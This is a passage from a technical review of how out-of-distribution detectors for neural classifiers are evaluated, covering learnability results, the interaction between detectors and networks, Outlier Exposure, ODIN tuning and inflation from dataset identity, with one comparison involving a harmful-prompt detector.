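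The difficulty is that $P_{\text{out}}$ is unknown. Li and colleagues accept an "anything else" class when its training examples represent the OOD inputs the classifier will receive, but they consider this unrealistic for problems such as driving, where each surprise is different. They also recommend pretraining on many classes, which they think helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

### When detection is learnable

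Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what any algorithm can achieve when trained only on ID data. They call detection learnable for a family of ID and OOD distribution pairs if a single algorithm gets, for every pair in the family, as close as we like to the best possible detector as its training set grows.

With no restriction on the distributions, detection is not learnable. One obstacle is overlap, where some inputs could come from either distribution. Suppose a certain kind of photograph makes up 20% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, and all other photographs are easy to tell apart. If 5% of inputs are OOD, accepting these photographs causes errors on 2.5% of all inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 19%, so the best detector accepts them. If half of all inputs are OOD, accepting them causes errors on 25% of inputs and rejecting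 them on 10%, so the best detector rejects them. The ID training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to choose between the two detectors.

Even if an OOD distribution doesn't overlap the training distribution, it might occupy any gap between the training examples. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR images has about 7,400 digits, so the result is little reassurance in practice.

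Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed when a gap separates ID from OOD inputs, as it may in far-OOD detection. Their result requires that the inputs lie in a bounded region and that the classifier can learn the known classes. They warn that near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID ones, and leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open problem. Detection is also learnable when there are finitely many possible ID distributions and, for each one, a single detector is nearly optimal on its ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) extends the theory to commonly used metrics.

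In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish two standards of learnability. The strict one requires a single number of training examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every distribution in the family. The weaker one lets that number depend on the distribution. Their results for real-valued inputs follow.

| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Weaker standard | Strict standard |
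|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of at least a known width | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a limited size |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The algorithm for the second row accepts an input only if no OOD distribution allowed by the assumption could have produced it. If the gap is wider than τ, any input within τ of a training example must be ID, so the algorithm accepts exactly those inputs. This is nearest-neighbour detection with *k* = 1 and a threshold of τ.

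The theorems support Li and colleagues' claim that ID data alone are not enough, but they apply to every detector trained on such data, whether or not it uses a classifier. The negative results also concern the worst case in a family, not the particular inputs a deployed system faces. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have favourable properties. But a classifier can destroy such a property. Photographs of cats and dogs look different, yet the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave them overlapping embeddings, so a detector based on distances between embeddings could no longer use that difference.

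### What imperfect separation is worth

A score can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful if it is higher for OOD inputs often enough. On average, the softmax score accepts 66.5% of OOD images and catches the other 33.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the earlier cost example, such a detector would lower the total for 1,000 inputs from 1,070 to about 938. It would break even if about one input in 150 were OOD.

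This is much less than the saving of 341 from a detector that catches 80%, but it is still worthwhile, like the modest gains for guard models. The actual saving would probably be larger, because the softmax score raises false alarms more often on images that the classifier mislabels. If dogs were the OOD inputs and the detector were no better than chance, it would catch 5% of them at the same false-alarm rate and save less than 4 per 1,000 inputs. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where the embeddings overlap almost completely.

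### What the oracle measures

An oracle trained and tested on the same OOD set may recognise that set, for example by its typical framing or resolution, without learning anything about novelty in general. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that most of the gain from fitting a detector this way disappears on OOD sets the detector has not seen. The oracle's AUROC is therefore an upper bound for detectors of its kind, not an estimate of what a detector could achieve without OOD examples.

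If the oracle still makes errors with this advantage, the embeddings probably overlap. The gap between the oracle and the Mahalanobis score is less informative, because part of it may come from features peculiar to one collection of images. The same is true of the gain of more than 10 points from choosing the best directions, because that choice also used the OOD test set.

The bound also holds only for linear detectors. If a feature were near 0 for ID inputs and equally likely to be near −3 or 3 for OOD inputs, a linear oracle would perform at chance, while the distance from 0 would separate the two groups perfectly. The term "irreducible error" is therefore too strong, since a nonlinear detector might remove that error.

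Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a similar gap and calls the findings complementary to those of Li and colleagues. A linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached an AUROC of at least 94% in all 24 standard pairings of ID and OOD images. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances reached between 75% and 100% on the 18 far-OOD pairings. In the hardest near-OOD case, CIFAR-10 images shown to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the better distance reached 63.5%, against 95.3% for the linear classifier. The lack of OOD examples therefore makes little difference in some tests and a large one in others.

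### Richer pretraining

The dogs and cats case depends on what the network has learned, which training on other data can change. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied eight collections of images, each from a single visual setting, such as tissue slides or satellite images. Features shared by all the images in such a collection don't help predict the label, so training tends to discard them. In six of the collections, the embeddings varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. The network could then fail to recognize even images from a completely different setting as novel.

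DINOv2, used without further training, wrongly accepted only 1.1% of images from other settings, but 81.2% of images of unseen classes from the same setting. Its embedding contained the features that identify a tissue slide but did not separate new types of tissue from known ones. Yang and colleagues therefore trained ordinary classifiers to reproduce the part of DINOv2's embedding that does not separate the known classes. With a ResNet-50, this reduced by 12.9 percentage points the share of images from other settings that the nearest-neighbour distance accepted, and the classifier remained as accurate as before. A classifier's own embedding can thus reveal more novelty if training preserves the necessary features, although here those features came from a network trained on far more than the ID data.

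Li and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-OOD's source images, sharply improved detection but barely changed ID accuracy. Such a network may do well because it already saw the supposedly new classes during pretraining. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture and ID data but different training methods, and found that higher ID accuracy did not generally bring better detection.

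Pretraining has not removed the problem on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) consists of OOD images found in ImageNet's validation set. With the best of 21 detectors, a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2% of them at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2, accepted 64.4%.

In some fields the embeddings contain little usable information. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector trained without OOD labels had a median AUROC within one point of chance, and even classifiers trained with those labels averaged only 54%. A new score for the same embeddings probably wouldn't help much there, but a model that learned different features might.

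## Whether detectors must share the same embeddings

A detector's AUROC depends on both its score and the embedding the score is computed from. Researchers who design scores usually run all of them on one frozen network, so that any difference in the results comes from the scores. An engineer deploying a classifier chooses a whole system, and might accept a weaker score on a better network. Methods such as Outlier Exposure retrain the network, so they cannot share an embedding with a post-hoc detector.

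### Choosing a score and choosing a system

The hypothetical results below, in percent, compare two scores on three networks. Score A caps large values in the embedding, and score B measures distances to training examples.

| Network | ID accuracy | AUROC of score A | AUROC of score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 93 | 92 | 88 |
| ResNet, stronger regularisation | 95 | 80 | 86 |
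| Transformer | 96 | 80 | 90 |

Comparing the two scores on only the first network would show A ahead by 4 points, while comparing them on only the transformer would show B ahead by 10. Each comparison would use the same frozen embedding for both scores, and each result would be correct for the network tested. But it would be a mistake for a paper to present either result as a property of the scores alone.

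Analysis of variance divides the variation in the six AUROCs into parts due to the score, the network, and the interaction between them. The AUROCs average 86, and their squared differences from 86 add up to 128. The difference between the scores' averages (84 and 88) accounts for 24 of this, or 19%, and differences between the networks' averages account for 52, or 41%. The remaining 52 is the interaction, the part that depends on which score is used with which network. Without an interaction, B would lead by 4 points on every network.

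The engineer has to choose between whole systems. Suppose that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, score A on the first network catches 80% of OOD inputs and score B on the transformer catches 75%. With the earlier penalties (10 for an error, 1 for an abstention) and 50 OOD inputs in every 1,000, the total penalty is about 819 for the first system and 571 for the second. The transformer's weaker detector adds about 23 to its total, but its higher accuracy reduces it by 271, so the engineer should choose the transformer. This result doesn't show which score is better.

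### One architecture, 56 ways of training

The interaction between detector and network is large in practice. *One Model, Many Behaviors* ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. The eight OOD test sets fell into four groups: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic. The researchers retuned the detectors' settings for each network because the defaults tend to suit ordinary training.

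The group of OOD images explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, the interaction between network and detector 21%, the network alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors do poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third. These shares depend on the mix of networks, which included some with an accuracy of only about 55% because they were trained on images altered to mislead them. The shares would probably be smaller among ordinary networks.

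Still, the interaction is clear among networks that an engineer might use in practice. The table shows the percentage of iNaturalist images that each of two detectors accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. MixUp trains on blends of two images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and the TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with further regularisation.

| Training | ID accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
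|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct clearly leads on the first three networks but loses on the fourth, which is also the most accurate. It caps large values, a method that relies on ID and OOD images activating the last layer differently. The newer recipes weaken that difference by shrinking the embeddings and setting more of their entries close to zero. Both detectors get worse as the classifier gets better, so an engineer who upgraded the network without retesting the detector could lose most of the detector's value.

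ASH, ReAct and SCALE (a method related to ASH) all performed best, or nearly best, on the original network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* suggests that they are overspecialised, since researchers probably developed them on similar networks. Other methods varied less. GRAM, which compares correlations between features in several layers with those of training images, lost an average of 1.7% compared with the original network. fDBD, which measures how far an embedding lies from the boundaries between classes, lost 2.2%. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, ahead of GRAM, so a method can be sensitive to training and still be a good choice on average.

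### Label noise

Mistakes in the training labels can also change which score looks best. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A Noisy Elephant in the Room*, studied this on small benchmarks and found that detection tended to be worse where label noise had lowered the classifier's accuracy. Detectors often confused misclassified ID images with OOD ones, so they had more chances to err when the classifier made more mistakes.

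This affects some scores much more than others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* measured how well detectors separate OOD images from each of two groups of ID images, those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 90.7% against the correctly classified images but 67.7% against the misclassified ones. For the nearest-neighbour distance, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%, and for GRAM, both were 89.7%.

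These figures show roughly how noisy labels could affect a comparison. If the classifier is right on 90% of ID images, the weighted averages are 88.4% for the softmax score and 88.6% for the neighbour distance, practically a tie. If noise lowers the accuracy to 70% and nothing else changes, the averages become 83.8% and 87.6%. The neighbour distance now seems clearly better, although neither formula has changed. But noise would also change the embeddings, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

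Across the 56 networks, however, average AUROC rose with accuracy only up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declined slightly.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Changing the architecture has similar effects. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct do worse on vision transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) does better. RMDS takes the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class and subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training images, so features that vary across all images count for less. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports the same pattern in a small test with four transformers. RMDS, GRAM and the nearest-neighbour distance still performed fairly well, but methods that reshape the network's activations got much worse.

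Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a vision transformer. They used four small ID data sets and five training runs for each setup. They looked for groups of leading scores with no statistically significant differences between them, rather than a single winner. They sorted OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in the embedding of a separate network, CLIP.

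| Task | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors on ID images | Scores based on softmax probabilities | Scores based on softmax probabilities |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares the direction of an embedding with the average direction of a class, and NNGuide combines energy with similarity to nearby training embeddings. The reconstruction error and the residual both measure how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data. pNML measures how easily the final layer could be refitted to give the input a different label. The two networks have almost no leading scores in common, except for detecting ID errors.

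Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect these differences to neural collapse, a pattern that often develops late in training. Each class's embeddings cluster around their average, the averages spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average. The direction of the dog average then summarizes the dog embeddings very well, which helps a score such as CTM. Their measure of misalignment between weights and averages was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer, so the transformer had collapsed much less.

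To test the connection, the study measured how much each pair of trained networks differed in geometry and in their rankings of the scores. The two differences had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the type of network and training, and the correlation remained after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. This is good evidence that the learned features strongly influence which scores do well, though it doesn't prove that collapse itself is the cause. The comparison between architectures is also confounded, because the transformer had been pretrained on other data and VGG-13 had not.

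If geometry determines the best score, an engineer might be able to choose a detector without OOD examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results to predict a shortlist of good scores from geometry alone, then applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18. They measured how far the best score on the shortlist fell behind the best of all 22 scores. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score used everywhere.

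That comparison favors the shortlist, which contained about eight scores and needed only one to be good. Compared with random shortlists of the same length, the gap was 36% smaller for near-OOD and middle sets and 65% smaller for far-OOD sets. An engineer would still have to choose among the eight. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones, so predicting a shortlist is not yet a substitute for testing scores on the network in question.

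### Normalisation is part of the embedding

Two detectors can run on the same network and still use different embeddings. The nearest-neighbour distance first scales every embedding to length one, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance leaves the lengths unchanged. When we compare them, both the formula and its input therefore differ.

Mahalanobis++ removes this difference. It computes the class averages and the covariance matrix from scaled training embeddings, scales the new input's embedding too, and then applies the usual Mahalanobis formula.

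Scaling embeddings to length 1 removes differences in their length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart, but both become (0.6, 0.8). This can help if embeddings of ordinary dogs vary widely in length for reasons unrelated to novelty, but it can hurt if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce short embeddings, because length would then help identify them.

In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests, Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it was rarely in the leading group on these small data sets. On ImageNet, however, it was the best of all the scores in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the plain version. The Mahalanobis distance's poor results on ImageNet in earlier benchmarks may therefore have been due more to the embeddings than to the use of a distance.

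A fair test would run the neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis distance on both raw and scaled embeddings, for four combinations in total. If the neighbour distance performs better only when the Mahalanobis distance uses raw embeddings, the advantage comes from scaling.

For the same reason, if one score benefits from some other change made before scoring, the scores compared with it should be able to use that change too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried keeping only the main directions of the embedding. On convolutional networks, using one set of directions for all classes improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons and usually helped CTM, fDBD and NNGuide. Using separate directions for the predicted class made CTM significantly worse on these networks, but on transformers it produced the largest gains of any filter.

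### A control with larger text embeddings

A new detector may also outperform its rivals because they use a weaker embedding. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Trust The Typical* when they tested T3, a detector of harmful prompts that learns only from safe ones. T3 embeds each prompt with three text encoders. For each encoder, it computes four measures of how the prompt's embedding relates to its neighbours, such as whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe prompt. It then fits a model to the measures for safe prompts and flags prompts whose measures do not fit that model.

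In the main experiments, the older OOD methods used only one encoder, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Ganguly and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with encoders of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows averages over six datasets of toxic and hateful text. It compares CIDER, the strongest of the older methods, with whichever of T3's two versions had the higher AUROC. "Safe prompts flagged" is the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts.

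| Embedding experiment | T3: AUROC | T3: safe prompts flagged | CIDER: AUROC | CIDER: safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 97.9 | 10.4 | 74.8 | 91.5 |
| 4-billion-parameter encoder | 90.2 | 34.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| 8-billion-parameter encoder | 92.2 | 31.1 | 75.5 | 86.4 |

Larger encoders barely helped CIDER, so the small encoder was not limiting its performance. The results only partly support Ganguly and colleagues' conclusion that T3's advantage comes from its method and not from the embedding. T3 keeps a large lead, but its false-alarm rate triples, rising from 2% to about 40% on one collection, OffensEval. Its most impressive figures evidently depend on the encoders used in the main experiment.

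The control also varies the size of the older methods' encoder but not the number of encoders. A stricter control would give CIDER and the others all three of T3's original encoders, for example by averaging each method's scores across them. If T3 still won by 80 points, the advantage would clearly come from its method.

### Finding the limit with a linear probe

When every score performs poorly on a network, the scores may be poor or the embedding may lack the necessary information. *MOOD*, the materials benchmark, uses a linear probe to distinguish these cases. Like Li and colleagues' oracle, the probe is trained on OOD labels, which ordinary detectors never get. If the probe separates in-distribution from OOD inputs and ordinary detectors do not, the embedding contains information that the detectors fail to use. If the probe fails too, a better score for the same embedding is unlikely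 to help much.

For each of the benchmark's five material properties, the researchers split a single collection of materials by a rule, such as whether a material is an oxide, and treated the larger group as ID. Because both groups come from the same collection, differences between data sources are less likely to help the probe separate them. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over all splits and four kinds of network.

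| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average of 15 detectors | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Shear modulus | 60.0 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Phonon frequency | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

*MOOD* attributes poor detection to the detectors when the probe scores at least 55% and at least 5 points above the detectors' average. By this rule, the detectors limit performance on the first two properties, and the embedding limits it on the other three.

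The diagnosis for the last three is quite convincing. A small neural network trained with the same labels did no better than the linear probe, so the probe probably didn't miss a simple nonlinear pattern. In many of these tests, the ID and OOD materials also differed substantially in chemical composition, yet the probe stayed close to chance, so the network being probed had discarded a difference that was present in its input. This is plausible for bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression, because a network may be able to predict it from coarse features such as density without keeping the details of composition.

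The diagnosis for refractive index and shear modulus is weaker. The probe leads the best detector, which uses the cosine similarity to the nearest training material, by only 3 and 4 points. If the 5-point rule used the best detector instead of the average, *MOOD* would classify both properties as mixed. The average also combines very different cases. The probe did significantly better than chance in 16 of 56 tests for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus, and in a few of them it separated the groups almost perfectly, which leaves a lot of signal for a better detector to find.

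If a network has discarded the relevant information, good and bad scores will all get about 50%, so a tie on that network is not evidence that they are equally good. The researchers therefore recommend the 116 tests for refractive index and shear modulus to anyone developing new detectors.

### Crossing scores with networks

A comparison that serves both designers and engineers would run every score on several networks and publish every result, not just the averages. The networks should cover different architectures and training methods, and include at least one that was not used to develop any of the scores. Training each network several times would show whether a difference between scores is larger than the variation between runs. Every score should have the same preprocessing options and the same tuning data, and be retuned for each network.

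Methods that retrain the network fit into such a table as additional rows. Researchers can run the old scores on the retrained network and, where possible, the new score on the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results for AugMix on ImageNet-1K, mentioned earlier, show what this reveals:

| Training | Maximum softmax probability | ASH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 82.2 |

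Using AugMix and ASH together raises the AUROC by 6.2 points. Changing only the score to ASH adds 2.2 points and changing only the training to AugMix adds 1.5, so the remaining 2.5 points come from combining them. A paper that reported only the baseline and the combined result could credit all 6.2 points to whichever part was new.

A fair comparison of methods that retrain the network should use the same architecture, ID data and pretraining for each, with a similar training budget. Otherwise a method may score higher because its network started from better features or trained for longer. Papers should also report ID accuracy with every AUROC, because a method that improves detection by a point but makes the classifier much less accurate is usually not worth using.

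Computing time can also affect which system is practical. Ganguly and colleagues timed several guard systems on batches of eight finished replies. T3, with its three encoders, took 69 milliseconds, compared with 41 for DuoGuard, a small guard model, and 677 for a version of LlamaGuard, a larger one. When T3 checked replies while a small language model was still writing them, it added 1.5% to the total time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not measure speed or memory use, so their leading groups may contain equally accurate scores that differ greatly in either.

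## Which out-of-distribution examples a detector may see before the test

Two detectors that use the same embedding can still be hard to compare if only one was developed with OOD examples. Suppose engineers add pictures of wolves to the training data of the cat-and-dog classifier and train it to abstain on them. If the OOD examples in the test are also pictures of wolves, the task is ordinary three-class classification. A high AUROC is then little evidence of how the system would treat a fox.

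OOD examples can influence a detector at four stages.

| Stage | What the OOD examples influence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the backbone | The features it computes | CLIP, trained on images and captions from the web |
| Training the classifier | The classifier's weights | Outlier Exposure |
| Tuning a score | One or two settings | *k* in the nearest-neighbour distance |
| Fitting a combination | The weights of several scores or features | Mahalanobis distances from several layers |

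### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual training loss. For an ID image *x* with label *y* and an OOD training image *x′*, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\right)$$

The term in brackets is smallest when all *K* classes get the same probability, and λ sets its weight. The term would be 2.02 for the aeroplane from the first section, with probabilities of 1.8% for cat and 98.2% for dog, and 0.69 if the probabilities were equal. Training on such images therefore brings the two logits closer together and lowers the maximum softmax probability towards 50%, so a threshold can flag these images.

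Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned trained classifiers with this loss. Their image outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, or from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and their text outliers came from Wikipedia. They set λ to 0.5 for every image test set and 1 for every text test set. The table gives the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, in percent.

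| Classifier's training data | Ordinary training | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7 | 97.7 |

The outliers did not have to resemble the test images. Training the house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. At a threshold that catches 95% of emojis, its false-alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

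But the outliers had to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD images no better than before. Using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as a much larger sample. Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest OOD images but slightly weakened detection of noise.

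The gains can shrink on unfamiliar test sets because the new loss term applies only to the outliers in training. The network can reduce this term using any feature that separates those outliers from the ID images. If the outliers are vehicles and buildings, straight edges and shiny surfaces may be enough. These features might also lower the network's confidence on a teapot, which is shiny, but not on a wolf, which has neither feature.

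Zhang and colleagues found such a pattern on CIFAR-100, using outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. Outlier Exposure raised the softmax score's near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3%, but its far-OOD AUROC only from 77.8% to 81.4%. The nearest-neighbour distance reached 82.4% on the far-OOD sets without using any outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the outliers' similarity to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Similarity cannot explain all of the benefit, however, because on CIFAR-10 the same outliers improved far-OOD detection almost as much as near-OOD detection.

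The two studies also differ in how strictly they separate training outliers from test images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets. This kept the exact test images out of training, but other images of the same classes could remain. Zhang and colleagues excluded whole classes, which the first version of OpenOOD did not always do.

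A fair comparison between methods that train on outliers should therefore give them all the same outliers and keep the outliers' classes out of the test. It should also report each test set separately, because an average can hide that a gain comes mostly from one set that resembles the training outliers.

### Tuning on the test sets

A detector can also gain an advantage from OOD examples without any retraining. ODIN, a post-hoc detector by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to the softmax score. It divides the logits by a temperature *T*, and it moves every pixel by a small step ε in the direction that raises the top probability:

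$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The step tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images, which makes the two easier to separate.

Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, or 210 combinations. For each OOD test set, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination that wrongly accepted the fewest of them, and tested it on the rest. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the detector's acceptance rate for cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%, with 95% of ID images accepted.

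*Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this procedure produces a separate step size for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. A deployed detector needs one step size for all inputs. *Generalized ODIN* therefore chooses the step size that most increases the score on ID images, which requires no OOD data.

Liang and colleagues state that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant", but later results cast some doubt on this. When Zhang and colleagues tuned ODIN on separate validation images, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9% for near-OOD images and 88.0% for far-OOD images, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for the plain softmax score. On ImageNet-1K, ODIN still beat the softmax score by four points on far-OOD images. The two studies also used different networks and test images, so the tuning may not fully explain their different results.

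Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured the problem more directly. They fitted a detector to separate an ID dataset from one OOD dataset, then tested it on new ID images and a different OOD dataset. They repeated this for 308 combinations of datasets, weighting ID and OOD images equally so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

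An ordinary network trained to separate the first two datasets did so almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the third dataset replaced the OOD data it had trained on. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the OOD data, the more the two-dataset test overestimated its accuracy. ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold to choose, was the best method on larger images, but Shafaei and colleagues found that its average accuracy there was below 80%.

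Tuning a few settings is less risky than training a network on OOD data, but it can still favour one method over another. Researchers should tune every method on the same validation images, try a similar number of settings for each, and use the chosen settings on every test set. OpenOOD provides separate validation images for this, but they come from Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O, which also supply test images. A setting that suits the style of either collection may therefore have a small advantage on the test set drawn from it.

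### Fitting a combination of scores

Some detectors use OOD examples to decide how much each of several scores should count. The full Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues computes a distance $M_\ell$ at each layer ℓ of the network and adds the distances together:

$$S(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

Logistic regression on validation images sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$. If those images include examples from the OOD test set, the layers that best detect that set can get larger weights. For example, early layers may respond strongly to the sharp edges of house numbers but not help detect wolves.

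Lee and colleagues criticised ODIN for needing OOD images that engineers rarely have, and reported that their own method performed as well when they tuned it without such images. Combining layers had improved their results, but in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark the method did worse with several layers than with one on all four ID datasets. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 73.9% with several layers and 89.7% with one. As with ODIN, differences in networks and test sets may explain part of the change.

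It is also possible to combine layers using ID data alone. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) converts each layer's distance into a *p*-value, the share of ID images that look at least as unusual at that layer. Fisher's method then combines them:

$$F = -2\sum_{\ell} \log p_\ell$$

An image with *p*-values of 0.5 at two layers gets a value of 2.8, while one with 0.04 and 0.10 gets 11.0. Nobody has to choose weights, and ID images are enough to set the threshold. The framework improved the Mahalanobis detector's results by 2.82% without perturbing the images.

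### How much of the gain is dataset identity

Researchers who fit a combination usually check it on held-out OOD images. This shows that the detector has not merely memorised individual images. But if the held-out images come from the same dataset as those used in the fit, the detector may have learned to recognise that dataset, like the oracle in Li and colleagues' experiments. Lee and Kang measured how much of the reported gain comes from recognising the dataset.

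They divided the ID validation images into halves *A* and *B*, and each OOD dataset *t* into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted each detector in two ways:

- In the within protocol, the detector is fitted on *A* and $t_a$.
- In the hold-out protocol, the detector is fitted on *A* and the corresponding halves of all the other OOD datasets.

Both protocols test on *B* and $t_b$. For a test on textures, the within protocol uses other textures in the fit, whereas the hold-out protocol might use plants, animals and everyday objects. If *w*(*t*) and *h*(*t*) are the AUROCs under the within and hold-out protocols, the inflation is their average difference over the set *T* of OOD datasets:

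$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

Lee and Kang measured it on 11 public ImageNet backbones with five OOD datasets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six OOD datasets.

The reference score was VarRatio, which has nothing to tune. It compares an input's distance to the closest class with how much its distances to all the classes vary. An ordinary dog is close to the dog average and far from most other class averages, so its closest distance is small and its distances vary a lot.

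The other fits range from a single constant to a neural network. A ridge fit is a weighted sum fitted with a penalty on large weights. Whitened features are embeddings rescaled so that ID inputs vary equally in every direction. The 13 summary scores include energy, the distance to the closest class and the gap between the two largest logits. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Fit | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
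|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Ridge on 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on 13 summary scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Ridge on whitened features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The ridge fit on whitened features appears almost perfect on ImageNet, 9.8 points above VarRatio, but its lead falls to 2.5 points when the fit excludes the whole test dataset. On CIFAR-100, the same fit appears to beat VarRatio by 13.7 points, but does 6.1 points worse than VarRatio with that exclusion.

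The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. With 95% of ID images accepted, an engineer relying on the within protocol would expect the ridge fit to miss 5% of OOD images on ImageNet, but it misses 35% when the dataset is held out. That is still slightly better than VarRatio, which misses 42%. On CIFAR-100, the ridge fit misses 80% of held-out OOD images, more than VarRatio's 73%.

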